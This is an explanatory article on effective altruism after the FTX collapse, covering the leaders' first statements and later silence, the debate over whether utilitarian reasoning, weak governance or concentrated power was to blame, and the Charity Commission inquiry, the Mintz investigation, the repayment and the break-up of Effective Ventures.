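# Effective altruism after the FTX collapse: the internal debate, the reforms and the damage to its reputation

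## Effective altruism, FTX and the first statements of November 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time, using evidence and reasoning to decide how. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford. Some members pay for malaria nets or campaign against factory farming. Others work on dangers that could kill a large part of humanity, such as engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Many of those who do hold to longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is one of the main moral priorities today. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known donor and later went to prison for fraud. EA's members have argued ever since over how far their own ideas and institutions were to blame.

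### The movement and its organisations

Effective altruism has no governing body, membership roll or elected leadership, and anyone may adopt the name, but a few organisations and donors set much of its direction. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the main conferences, supports local groups and maintains the EA Forum, the public website where most of the debate over FTX took place. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. In 2022 all three were legally projects of Effective Ventures (EV), which consisted of two charities, one British and one American. EV explained in early 2023 that these charities had also used CEA's name until recently. Many effective altruists thought the projects were separate nonprofits.

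Open Philanthropy, which had long been the movement's largest funder, stood outside this structure. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune through the foundation. Members disagreed about who was responsible for the movement as a whole. After the collapse, one Forum reader complained that they had always assumed Open Philanthropy oversaw EA's ties with Bankman-Fried. Another replied that, as far as they knew, the foundation had never seen itself in that role.

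Several people held posts at more than one of these organizations. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, co-founded CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, and sat on the board of EV's British charity. Nick Beckstead sat on both EV boards while he ran Bankman-Fried's foundation.

### How Bankman-Fried came to stand for it

MacAskill was probably Bankman-Fried's first personal contact with the movement. He described their meeting in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024). In 2012 MacAskill was touring universities to talk about careers. Before a talk in Boston he had lunch with Bankman-Fried, a student who had been active on an online forum about utilitarian ethics. Bankman-Fried told him that his parents, both Stanford law professors, had raised him as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by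 their outcomes. He and MacAskill discussed "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street. MacAskill thought Bankman-Fried might have given away half his pay there, mostly to animal welfare but also, MacAskill believed, to CEA and 80,000 Hours.

The *Timeline of FTX collapse* says that Sam Bankman-Fried founded his trading firm, Alameda Research, in November 2017 and FTX in May 2019. Alameda had close ties to the movement from the start, as Tara Mac Aulay left CEA to found it with him. She and many others left in early 2018 after a dispute over how he ran the company. MacAskill heard their complaints that Bankman-Fried was reckless and thought the firm might fail. He told Clearer Thinking that when it prospered instead, most of the people he knew from the dispute concluded that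 they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. One of them kept most of his savings on FTX.

In early 2021, when Bankman-Fried's wealth was in the billions, MacAskill contacted him again to ask whether he still planned to give it away. Bankman-Fried did, and sooner than MacAskill had expected. The FTX Foundation opened its main grant programme, the Future Fund, in February 2022 and planned to give out between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Beckstead led the fund, and MacAskill became an unpaid, part-time adviser. MacAskill pressed for the fund to have a separate name because he thought tying a charity's reputation to a crypto company was a mistake.

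By then a large share of the money that EA organisations expected to spend depended on Bankman-Fried's holdings. In May 2022, *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) compared Bankman-Fried's estimated $24 billion with the roughly $14 billion behind Open Philanthropy. MacAskill supposed that the Future Fund might grant $300 million that year, or about 30% of all the money the movement moved, and urged organisations to plan for such sums. He argued that projects able to absorb a great deal of money now mattered more, and frugality less, than in 2013, when CEA's staff worked in the basement of an estate agent's office and lunched on baguettes and hummus.

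The amount actually donated was far smaller. The FTX Foundation and related nonprofits put it at $190 million, Gamboa (2022) reported in the week after the collapse. Some of that went to the movement's central organisations. Fortune (2022) listed Future Fund grants of $13.9 million to CEA and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another EV project. In May, MacAskill had noted that crypto assets are hard to value and that funding could shrink a lot, "especially if FTX crashes". He also called a bad reputation one of the leading existential risks to the community, but he was referring to extravagance, and he cited Bankman-Fried, a vegan who drove a Toyota Corolla, as a good example.

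The picture of Bankman-Fried as a frugal billionaire had spread widely, and 80,000 Hours presented him on its website as a model of a high-impact career. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation close to the movement, which took money from the Future Fund. He wrote after the collapse that he had objected to such stories when they appeared, and that he knew Bankman-Fried was living in one of the most lavish properties in the Bahamas. By his own account, he told few people and did not speak out publicly.

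### The collapse

In early November 2022 a leaked Alameda balance sheet frightened FTX's customers into withdrawing their deposits, and FTX could not pay because Alameda had been using the money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November and Bankman-Fried resigned (Brewster, 2022, *Silicon Valley braces for the legal fallout from FTX*). His paper fortune, $26 billion in March according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), fell to almost nothing. Three of his senior colleagues pleaded guilty. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

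### What leaders said in the first days

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing. In an open letter on the EA Forum, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded them. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. A journalist posted the letter on Twitter, and by the next morning the business press had reported it, including Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*.

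On the same day, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022). He told grantees that the foundation had no money in FTX, that it would pause most new longtermist commitments for about a month, and that it would have to be choosier from then on because many more projects would be asking it for support. He gave a one-word answer, "No," to the question of whether fraud could be justified if it raised huge sums for good causes. He said at first that he did not understand the situation well enough to judge the allegations, but three days later he added a note saying that FTX had very likely committed "outrageous, unacceptable fraud".

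MacAskill's own condemnation came on 11 November, in a series of Twitter posts that he copied to the Forum. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to rescue Alameda. If so, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", and he did not know whether his rage at Bankman-Fried or his sadness at having fallen for the deception was the stronger. To show that the movement had never approved of doing harm for good ends, he pointed to things its leaders had published before the collapse:

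- passages in his own book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*;
- a passage in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, which tells readers to keep their integrity however high the stakes;
- an essay in which Karnofsky called maximisation "perilous" and recommended moderation;
- CEA's guiding principles, which include integrity.

People soon disagreed about whether such texts described how members really reasoned. MacAskill immediately conceded part of the critics' case. People inside and outside the movement had worried that someone might misuse its ideas to cause harm. He had thought this speculative and unlikely, but now wrote that he had probably been wrong.

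The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) followed on 12 November with a seven-sentence *Statement on recent events* (2022). CEA wrote that if Bankman-Fried and others had lied to customers or defrauded them, they had not acted on the principles of effective altruism, and that effective altruism was "not about a single individual". The leaders of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, condemned any fraud or misuse of customers' money in equally strong terms (Wildeford, Davis and colleagues, in *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*).

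Two responses were less quick to distance the movement from Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours admitted in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it had celebrated his success and had written about encouraging him to earn to give. It took down the passages that praised him but left some mentions of him so that readers could see what it had once published. Moskovitz was blunter, arguing in a tweet quoted by Fortune that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient rationalisation for it, and that both were bad.

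Nearly all the condemnations began with an "if", and forum members disagreed about how to read this. A month later, an anonymous member complained that MacAskill's posts had played the event down and distanced him from Bankman-Fried, whom he had known for years and had recommended to others. A reply credited MacAskill for stating his uncertainty when many people were looking for someone to blame. On 11 November he was relying, by his own account, on press reports and other public information about the missing deposits, and the conditional wording fairly reflected that. But the leaders left out what they themselves had known of Bankman-Fried, which they could have described without waiting for a court to establish the facts.

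### The silence that followed

Under MacAskill's posts, members asked whether he had been Bankman-Fried's mentor, what checks he had made before joining the Future Fund, and why he had put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk about a multibillion-dollar stake in Twitter. Under the letter from Beckstead and colleagues, former Alameda employees argued over what had happened in 2018. One described poor financial controls and a founder who took needless risks. This person had also heard that colleagues took their concerns to EA leaders, and promised that the names would come out eventually. Another, who had left at the same time, disputed parts of the story and saw "no elaborate conspiracy". A third member had asked EA leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and learned only that early Alameda had gone through a difficult break-up. These were recollections, some second-hand, and only the leaders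 concerned could confirm or correct them.

The head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who was also handling the response of Effective Ventures (EV), told the Effective Altruism Forum to expect much less information than people would want, because lawyers would examine every word, the facts were still unclear and everyone was overworked. On 18 November, Karnofsky (2022) gave a different reason for waiting in *My takes on the FTX situation will mostly be cold, not hot*. He expected to think better after some weeks or months, and to write more honestly once fewer hostile readers were looking for a damaging quotation. He knew some members feared that the delay would make the community trust its leaders less, and he published the post as a compromise with them.

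A former law-firm partner made the fullest case for silence. He had spent years on the Lehman Brothers litigation and had just lost a Future Fund grant. He argued that opposing lawyers can make an innocent slip of memory look like a lie, and that a public account also draws in other people, including blameless ones. If the account contains mistakes, he said, the bankruptcy's lawyers waste hours on them at the expense of the customers waiting for their money. Other litigators on the Forum agreed.

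Habryka objected to this advice, arguing that "legal risk" mostly meant risk to particular people and organisations rather than to the movement. If EA had played a part in one of the largest frauds of the century, he thought, learning from it was worth a few hundred hours of legal proceedings. Others pointed out that the lawyers might want silence for five to seven years. During that time, everyone who kept quiet would remain under suspicion, and people with undisclosed legal interests of their own would be helping to decide on reforms. The movement prided itself on open criticism, but it had no way to examine its leaders at the time of its worst failure. Many members found this as troubling as the fraud, which they could at least blame on someone else. Some saw nothing wrong with the delay. One asked why answers were so urgent and thought caution was a healthy change after so much recklessness.

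The boards of Effective Ventures (EV) withheld even reassuring facts. MacAskill and Beckstead had stepped back from EV's decisions about FTX in early November, but the boards did not announce it, and in December a Forum member was still demanding that they do so. Howie Lempel became interim chief executive of EV's British charity in mid-November, but the public learned of it only in early 2023. Legal advice does not obviously explain that kind of delay. The boards conceded in early 2023 that they had been wrong not to invest more in transparency.

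MacAskill gave his own explanation on 18 April 2024, in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). He wrote that he had drafted a blog post soon after the collapse, but that his lawyers opposed any public comment and kept postponing the date when it would be safe. By March 2023 he was ready to publish anyway. EV had by then hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX, and the investigators objected that his words might influence other witnesses. He recalled them saying that the draft had almost made them consider resigning. The investigators finished their report in December 2023. MacAskill still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right course would have been. He also answered the question about Musk that members had asked him seventeen months earlier, saying that Bankman-Fried had thought Twitter a good investment and that he himself had only meant to introduce the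 two men.

His account makes it hard to dismiss the legal advice as a pretext in his case, but he spoke only for himself. The replies split much as they had in 2022. One reader with twenty years in a multinational company thought the lawyers had been right and that EA should present itself as another victim of the fraud. Another answered that outsiders had no reason to believe this without evidence, and that lawyers are poorly placed to weigh a community's loss of trust. The same month, in the comments on Rebecca Kagan's *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* (2024), a member asked why EA had still not paid even one investigator to find out what had happened and publish the findings. Zachary Robinson, who had become CEA's chief executive about six weeks earlier, replied that he wanted to address such questions properly and would wait until he had time.

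## The debate over causes: utilitarian reasoning, weak governance and concentrated power

While the movement's leaders stayed quiet on legal advice, other members argued about why Bankman-Fried, a fellow effective altruist, had committed an enormous fraud. Some blamed his professed utilitarian ethics. Others thought that effective altruists had relied on trust for too long in running their organisations, or that too few people controlled the money. Each explanation implied a different remedy, from blunter warnings in career advice to new rules about who awards grants.

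### Naive utilitarianism and the doubling bet

According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. People can accept this as a standard for judging acts without using it to make each decision. A naive utilitarian does use it for each decision, choosing whichever option they estimate will do the most good, even if that means lying or stealing. Most utilitarian philosophers advise against this because people's estimates are often wrong, usually in their own favour, and because nobody can rely on a person who keeps promises only when they calculate that it does the most good. According to Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have worked to narrow the gap between their theory and common-sense morality. A philanthropist quoted in *Works in progress the long journey to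 doing good better* called utilitarianism an "intellectual North Star" but obeyed the law and ordinary moral limits from day to day, without calculating each time whether breaking them would do more good.

One Forum member illustrated the difference between naive and more careful utilitarian reasoning with a case close to FTX's. Someone owns two companies, one of them short of cash, and could quietly lend it money from the other's customer accounts. If all goes well, the customers will never know and the owner will have more to donate. A naive utilitarian may see only gains, but one who allows for error will notice that the argument for the loan depends entirely on the owner's belief that the money will come back, which a desperate owner is badly placed to judge.

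Critics' best evidence of how Bankman-Fried thought came from an interview he gave months before the collapse, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. He agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, valuing a gamble only by its average outcome. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

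One round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. After *n* rounds, the expected value is 1.02ⁿ times its starting value, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
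| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

Each further round raises the expected value, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. Cowen compared this to the St. Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a game with infinite expected winnings that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered that one might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence". The chance of surviving ten rounds is about 1 in 840. Someone can judge acts by their outcomes and still refuse to play. If they value a world at the square root of its welfare, for example, playing the first round is worth only 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, times as much as keeping what they already have.

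Before agreeing to treat the game as a pure hypothetical, Bankman-Fried stipulated that the two Earths must not affect each other and asked how anyone could know that the odds were as stated. Elsewhere in the interview he sounded less naive. He had no objection in principle to eating animals that had lived happy lives, but he ate no meat because weighing up every meal took too much thought and he had tried for six months to cut down gradually without success. More cautious utilitarians give the same kind of reason for following fixed rules.

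At the sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, paired the remark with the interview. The exchange is good evidence of an extreme attitude to risk, but it doesn't explain the theft, because a risk-neutral trader can gamble away his own fortune honestly, and FTX's customers had not agreed to any bet.

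### "Risky beneficentrism" and the fear of overcorrecting

A member who drafted a long Forum post in February 2023, and published it that September, gave a broader version of the charge. The post's name for the problem was "risky beneficentrism", beneficentrism being the view that helping others is a central part of morality. Its author listed five traits that could push people who care a great deal about doing good towards recklessness:

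- a high appetite for risk;
- scope sensitivity, or caring in proportion to the number of lives at stake;
- unilateralism, or acting on one's own judgement without waiting for others to agree;
- a readiness to break social norms for the greater good;
- other forms of naive consequentialism, such as ignoring an act's indirect effects.

The author saw all five in Bankman-Fried and thought they also explained why nobody stopped him. Outsiders might have been alarmed by the gambling, the move to the Bahamas and the lax management, but effective altruists saw a bold, unconventional person pursuing an enormous good. That part of the argument is persuasive whatever Bankman-Fried believed, because it concerns what other people were willing to overlook. The author acknowledged that the movement's writers had warned against such thinking for years, and concluded that promoting effective altruism might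 inevitably produce some of it.

In the comments, the author tried to quantify the movement's responsibility. By the author's estimate, effective altruists were perhaps 10,000 of the world's roughly 10 billion people, or one in a million, yet they accounted for roughly one in ten of history's worst frauds, which made them over-represented by a factor of about 100,000. A sceptic replied that the size of a fraud is mostly luck and that the relevant count was of people willing to commit one, which for the movement was a single case. The sceptic estimated that 1–2% of the start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator commit substantial fraud, so one fraud among every 50 to 100 companies founded by effective altruists would be ordinary. Both calculations rest on one event, so neither is strong evidence. The sceptic compared the movement to someone who lends a friend a car that is then used as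 the getaway vehicle in a robbery, and whose main fault is poor judgement of character. The author answered that the movement had also supplied Alameda with most of its early money and staff, and Bankman-Fried with much of his reputation.

Other members had worried from the start that the community would learn too much from one disaster. Within about a week of the collapse, *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* warned against several conclusions people were already drawing, and against giving new authority to the movement's long-standing opponents. A supporter added that sometimes a bad actor simply fools people, and that this reveals little about the organisations around him. Another reader thought it absurd to call the failure of an unregulated offshore exchange, whose founder also ran a trading firm, unforeseeable. The supporter replied that most people in the crypto industry had thought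 FTX unusually respectable. Both may be right, since fraud in crypto was common enough to plan for even though few people expected it at FTX.

### What Bankman-Fried believed

MacAskill's view of the crime changed. In *A personal statement on FTX*, written in November 2022, he rejected the idea that ends justify means and supposed that Bankman-Fried thought he was above such limits. By April 2024, when he spoke to Clearer Thinking, he believed that Bankman-Fried had been a sincere utilitarian but had not reasoned his way to fraud. He argued that if Bankman-Fried had been faking his convictions since he was a student, it would have been "the most wild long con ever", and that a con man would have been unlikely to court regulators and the press as FTX did. But he also thought the fraud was a terrible bet by utilitarian standards, since exposure would ruin the causes the money was supposed to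 help. He thought hubris and a general indifference to risk were more likely explanations. He also mentioned moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad.

MacAskill's argument doesn't rule out that Bankman-Fried thought the fraud was a good bet, even though it was a bad one. Critics of naive utilitarianism expect its followers to misjudge the odds in this way. One Forum member thought the real lesson was that people who intend to act on such calculations need firm limits on what they will do, whether Bankman-Fried calculated badly or not at all. MacAskill also had a personal stake in the answer, because he had introduced Bankman-Fried to the movement. But he did not use his theory to defend utilitarianism, in which he put only about 3% credence. He said that a clever calculation in favor of seriously violating ordinary morality is almost certainly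 wrong.

In November 2022, in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, Bankman-Fried disowned his earlier statements that one should not do unethical things for the greater good, and agreed that his talk of ethics had been mostly, though not entirely, a front. Many critics took this as proof that effective altruism itself was a sham, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, though his spokesperson insisted that he deeply believed in it. The philosopher Eden Lin, in a comment that Daily Nous added to its article, suggested that only his professed respect for common-sense prohibitions was a front. On that reading, he cared about doing good but had only pretended to accept moral limits on how to do it. The messages can therefore support either the view that he never meant what he said about ethics or the view that he was a naive utilitarian.

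The criminal trial could not settle whether utilitarian reasoning or greed drove Bankman-Fried, because a jury can find that a man meant to deceive without deciding why. Blaming utilitarian reasoning assumes that he believed in it and that it guided him when he used the deposits, while calling his altruism a cover for greed assumes the opposite. Moskovitz saw a gambler who kept doubling down to save his reputation and wealth, an explanation that requires no moral theory. Another member of the movement doubted that anyone would find a document in which Bankman-Fried justified the theft by its results, and expected his motives to be a muddle of altruism, pride and self-preservation. The arguments about governance and power do not depend on his motives.

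### Weak governance

James Fodor, a long-standing member of the movement, argued on the Forum that the collapse belonged to a pattern. Effective altruists, he wrote, often founded organisations as small groups of young friends with large ambitions and little experience of management. They admired start-ups, trusted people who shared their values, and found philosophy more interesting than audits. He listed earlier failures at organisations in or near the movement:

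- a theft of more than $100,000 from the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, in 2009;
- poor records, rapid changes of chief executive and weak board oversight at CEA between 2016 and 2019;
- inadequate financial records at 80,000 Hours in 2018;
- reports of unhealthy power relations at several organisations on the movement's fringes.

To these he added the loose conflict-of-interest rules at FTX and the Future Fund. He wanted every organisation to be able to state who answered to whom, how it handled conflicts of interest, and where people could raise concerns anonymously. He did not claim that effective altruism was worse at this than other movements, and said he had no data to compare them. His list shows that the problem kept coming back, which is reason enough to fix it, but not that anything specific to effective altruism caused it.

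Several members objected that none of this had any bearing on the crime. Effective altruists did not govern FTX, and many of those who had helped to start Alameda left partly because of how it was run. Even if the Future Fund had had a model board, Alameda would still have spent the customers' deposits. One commenter thought the fund's governance had been fine and that FTX should be compared with other crypto start-ups. In testimony to Congress in December 2022, FTX's new management blamed the failure on a handful of inexperienced people who held all the control and had almost none of the usual safeguards. This supported part of the objection, because those safeguards were missing inside the exchange, where no charity had authority.

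The objection refutes the claim that a better-run foundation would have prevented the fraud, but the foundation did more than hand out money. Another member, who reviewed the movement's dealings with FTX in detail, thought the movement's most serious contribution was to make Bankman-Fried look trustworthy. The writer of a profile published by Sequoia Capital, one of FTX's investors, called Bankman-Fried an "ethical maximalist" and said he would rather trust him with his money than a libertarian like himself. The reviewer admitted that the effect was probably modest, because most investors wanted profits and most customers liked the product. Still, the foundation and its well-known staff gave Bankman-Fried a good reputation that he could use in business, and they could have asked for something in return.

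MacAskill said in 2024 that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a little, but that knowing FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer would have helped far more. Outsiders such as charities could have asked about these basics without judging anyone's character. Venture capital firms had put around $2 billion into the company without insisting that it have them, so a charity's questions might not have changed how FTX was run, but a charity that received bad answers could at least have kept its distance.

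After the collapse, MacAskill urged effective altruists to give up what he called "EA exceptionalism", the assumption that people who care about doing good must also be unusually honest. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he cited the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. By his figures, courts had found about 10% of its signatories guilty of or liable for financial crimes, and 4% had spent at least a night in prison.

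Members disagreed about how much formality the movement could tolerate. Some feared that committees and paperwork would destroy the speed that let small groups achieve a great deal. Others answered that a software company can recover from a broken product more easily than a charity can from a scandal. Another commenter thought both sides were confusing bureaucracy with transparency. This commenter argued that publishing the reasons for a large decision takes little effort, but that most of the movement's central organisations would fall well short of the openness that GiveWell, the charity evaluator, demands of the groups it recommends.

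### Concentrated power

Carla Zoe Cremer made a related criticism before the collapse. According to *The good delusion* (2022), a German magazine presented her in 2017, at 22, as a model convert to effective altruism. She did a day's trial at Alameda in 2018 and later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks. In a May 2022 podcast she accused the movement of "a great hunger for and blindness to power", and she returned to the theme in her Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared the essay on the Forum, where one reader noted that she did not consider longtermism or utilitarianism the main cause of Bankman-Fried's conduct. She was concerned that a community claiming to manage risks for all humanity relied on the good judgement of a few people and had no dependable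 way of catching their mistakes.

Many members had independently come to the same worry. Five days after the bankruptcy, Deogin (2022) wrote in *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* that members had deferred to a small, unaccountable group because they assumed it was uniquely good at noticing dangers. FTX had badly damaged that assumption. Another member argued that for two years, staying close to Bankman-Fried had kept people close to his money, while keeping away had hurt their careers, so it was weak evidence that he had changed when former critics of Alameda later worked with him.

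Cremer proposed protection for whistleblowers, more openness about who influences funding, and experiments with spreading grant decisions among more people. She said she had suggested such ideas to MacAskill before the collapse and followed up with concrete next steps. By her account, he replied that he was busy and would pass them to his team, and she heard nothing more. She described the measures as standard defences against misconduct in large organisations and denied wanting to put every decision to a vote.

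Some members of the movement had doubts about FTX before it collapsed. One checked old notes and found a prediction from November 2021 that customers had a 10% chance per year of losing their money. The forecast fell to 5% in March 2022, and it was about hacks and bad investments, not fraud. Another had looked into FTX a little but saw no way to act on vague suspicions, and found that "pretty damning". A confidential whistleblowing system could have combined these doubts with the complaints from Alameda's former staff, but nobody has shown that together they would have proved a crime. One commenter thought that reporting what happened in 2018 might have protected the movement but not FTX's customers. Cremer replied that people who asked only whether her reforms would have stopped this one disaster were missing the point. She argued that safeguards make many kinds of failure less likely, and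 that no one should expect them to rule out a particular one.

Cremer's case for spreading out funding decisions is harder to assess. She cited the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the modellers Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argue that groups with varied perspectives can reach better decisions than a few of the most able individuals. But some of her readers noticed that the Future Fund had already spread out its decisions more than other large funders in the movement. It gave many outside people budgets to award grants as they saw fit, though all the money still came from one man. Cremer had welcomed the scheme, but as far as she knew, no one measured how well it worked.

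The fund's example didn't settle whether critics like Cremer deserved more attention. One reader of *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* used Bayes' rule to argue that they did, even the hostile ones, if their view of the movement had made such a crisis more likely than the leaders' view had. If a member had given the critics a 20% chance of being right, and a crisis of this kind was twice as likely if they were, the member should raise that figure to about 33% after the collapse. The reader warned that critics often make vague predictions more specific after the event, but thought that some had been fairly specific about the dangers of concentrated power.

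Others objected to the burdens that reform would impose. A supporter who ran projects on kidney donation and vaccine trials thought whistleblower protection was obviously worthwhile. He conceded that more democratic funding was complicated and would slow organisations down, but thought FTX's collapse had made those drawbacks easier to justify. One critic disliked Cremer's suggestion that the movement owed outsiders answers, because it put a burden on people trying to prevent disasters that it did not put on people who did nothing. Cremer replied that anyone who claims to reduce risks on behalf of all humanity should expect the rest of humanity to ask who chose them.

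The greatest practical difficulty was that donors decide where their money goes and can give elsewhere if members try to take that decision away from them. One commenter asked what the community could have done, except refuse the money, if Bankman-Fried had insisted on running his foundation his own way. On this view, Open Philanthropy worked through professional staff because Moskovitz and Tuna chose to let it, and nobody could have demanded the same of Bankman-Fried. Charities could still set their own conditions for accepting large gifts or avoid depending on a single donor, though either might leave them with less to spend. They could also protect whistleblowers without asking their donors.

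## Investigations, reorganisation and the test of 2026

While Forum members argued over causes, Effective Ventures (EV) had to answer to a regulator, FTX's creditors and lawyers it had hired to investigate its conduct. Its two charities had accepted millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried's foundation.

### Interim chief executives and the Charity Commission

Lempel ran the British charity as interim chief executive, and Zachary Robinson, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, took the same post at the American one. Kagan, then a member of the American board, explained on the Forum that project leads would still run their projects and be responsible for mistakes in them. Lempel and Robinson handled matters that affected all the projects, including the legal response. Kagan added that some of their errors would be harder for ordinary Forum users to see.

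EV's British charity reported FTX's bankruptcy as a serious incident to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry in December 2022 and announced it the following month. It set out to examine whether the charity's assets were at risk, whether the trustees were meeting their legal duty to protect them, and how well they governed the charity. In *Statement On Charity Commission Inquiry Into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, Lempel promised full cooperation and said the charity did not need FTX-related money to keep operating.

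The Commission published a mostly favourable report in May 2024. It found that the trustees had complied with their duties and acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had ringfenced the money from FTX, taken independent legal advice, and kept anyone with an actual or apparent conflict of interest out of decisions about that money. The Commission was less happy with the earlier period, when EV had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest, and there was a "lack of clarity" about past ones. Even so, it found no evidence that an unmanaged conflict had affected the FTX grants or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

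The missing process was a serious gap because Beckstead, one of EV's trustees, ran the foundation that was giving its projects some of their largest grants. Any ordinary conflicts policy would have applied to him first. EV reported this part unevenly. Its press statement (Effective Ventures, 2024) welcomed the Commission's remark that it had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", but did not explain what the things were. *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, a summary that EV posted on the Forum, did explain them.

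One reader was frustrated that a core organisation in a movement known for criticising ineffective charities had lacked basic controls. Another summarised the full report in a sentence, writing that EV had fallen below the expected standard in several areas and had since fixed the problems to the Commission's satisfaction. The post's author agreed that the full report gave a more rounded picture than the summary. Others were impressed because they had expected the regulator to close the case without praising anyone.

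### The Mintz investigation

The Commission examined one charity's finances and trustees. Mintz, a law firm EV hired soon after the collapse, investigated EV's wider relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent eleven years as a federal prosecutor in the Manhattan office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and interviewed dozens of people.

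On 13 December 2023 Robinson announced that the Mintz investigation had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its employees, trustees and project leaders, had known about the fraud. Halperin confirmed this on the Forum the next day and pointed out that it was consistent with the trial testimony of three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who had said that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

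EV published no other finding. Robinson said that publishing the rest could expose information people had shared in confidence and waive legal privileges that EV wanted to keep. He acknowledged that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern and said he would share other lessons later.

Many members were concerned about what leaders had known of Bankman-Fried's conduct short of a crime. In March 2023 TIME had reported that, years before FTX failed, people who knew him from Alameda's early days warned several of the movement's leaders that he was dishonest and negligent in running the firm. These warnings did not give the leaders advance knowledge of the theft, so the Mintz finding and the TIME report can both be true. If only four people knew of the fraud, as the witnesses testified, investigators were always unlikely to find a fifth at a charity. They were much better placed to establish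 who had received the warnings, what those people did about them, and why the movement went on to present him as a model donor. EV has not published any conclusions the investigators may have reached on these questions.

EV's reasons carry some weight. Witnesses who expect their words to be published on the Forum will say less, and so will witnesses in the next investigation. But these reasons justify withholding testimony better than they justify withholding every judgement about how the organisation had behaved. A short account without names or quotations might have met the first concern, though only EV's lawyers could say whether it would have met the second.

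Kagan resigned from the American board in 2023 and explained why in April 2024. She had disagreed seriously with the board and the movement's leaders over their conduct before and after the collapse. She supported repaying the money and separating the projects, but she also wanted outsiders to investigate the movement's mistakes with FTX and the results to be made public. Other Forum writers asked for the same. EV had commissioned an outside investigation, but as the client it decided what to publish. Nobody has since carried out the kind of inquiry Kagan described.

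### Repayment and the break-up of Effective Ventures

In the same announcement, Robinson said the two charities had settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate and paid it $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew what it was for and approved, so EV's projects could promise new donors that their gifts would not go towards the settlement.

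He also announced that EV would give up its projects, and that CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the others would each become a separate legal entity with its own leadership, operations staff and board. EV had let new projects start work without first setting up a charity, but the projects also shared legal troubles, which became clear when FTX collapsed. A claim for FTX money against EV was a problem even for projects that had never dealt with Bankman-Fried. Robinson thought separation would make the movement more resilient, and expected the process to take one to two years.

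Members had to ask more than once what would become of EV itself before Robinson answered that its legal status was undecided, but that he did not expect it to host several projects again. The Commission's report did not change the plan, and 80,000 Hours completed its separation in 2025.

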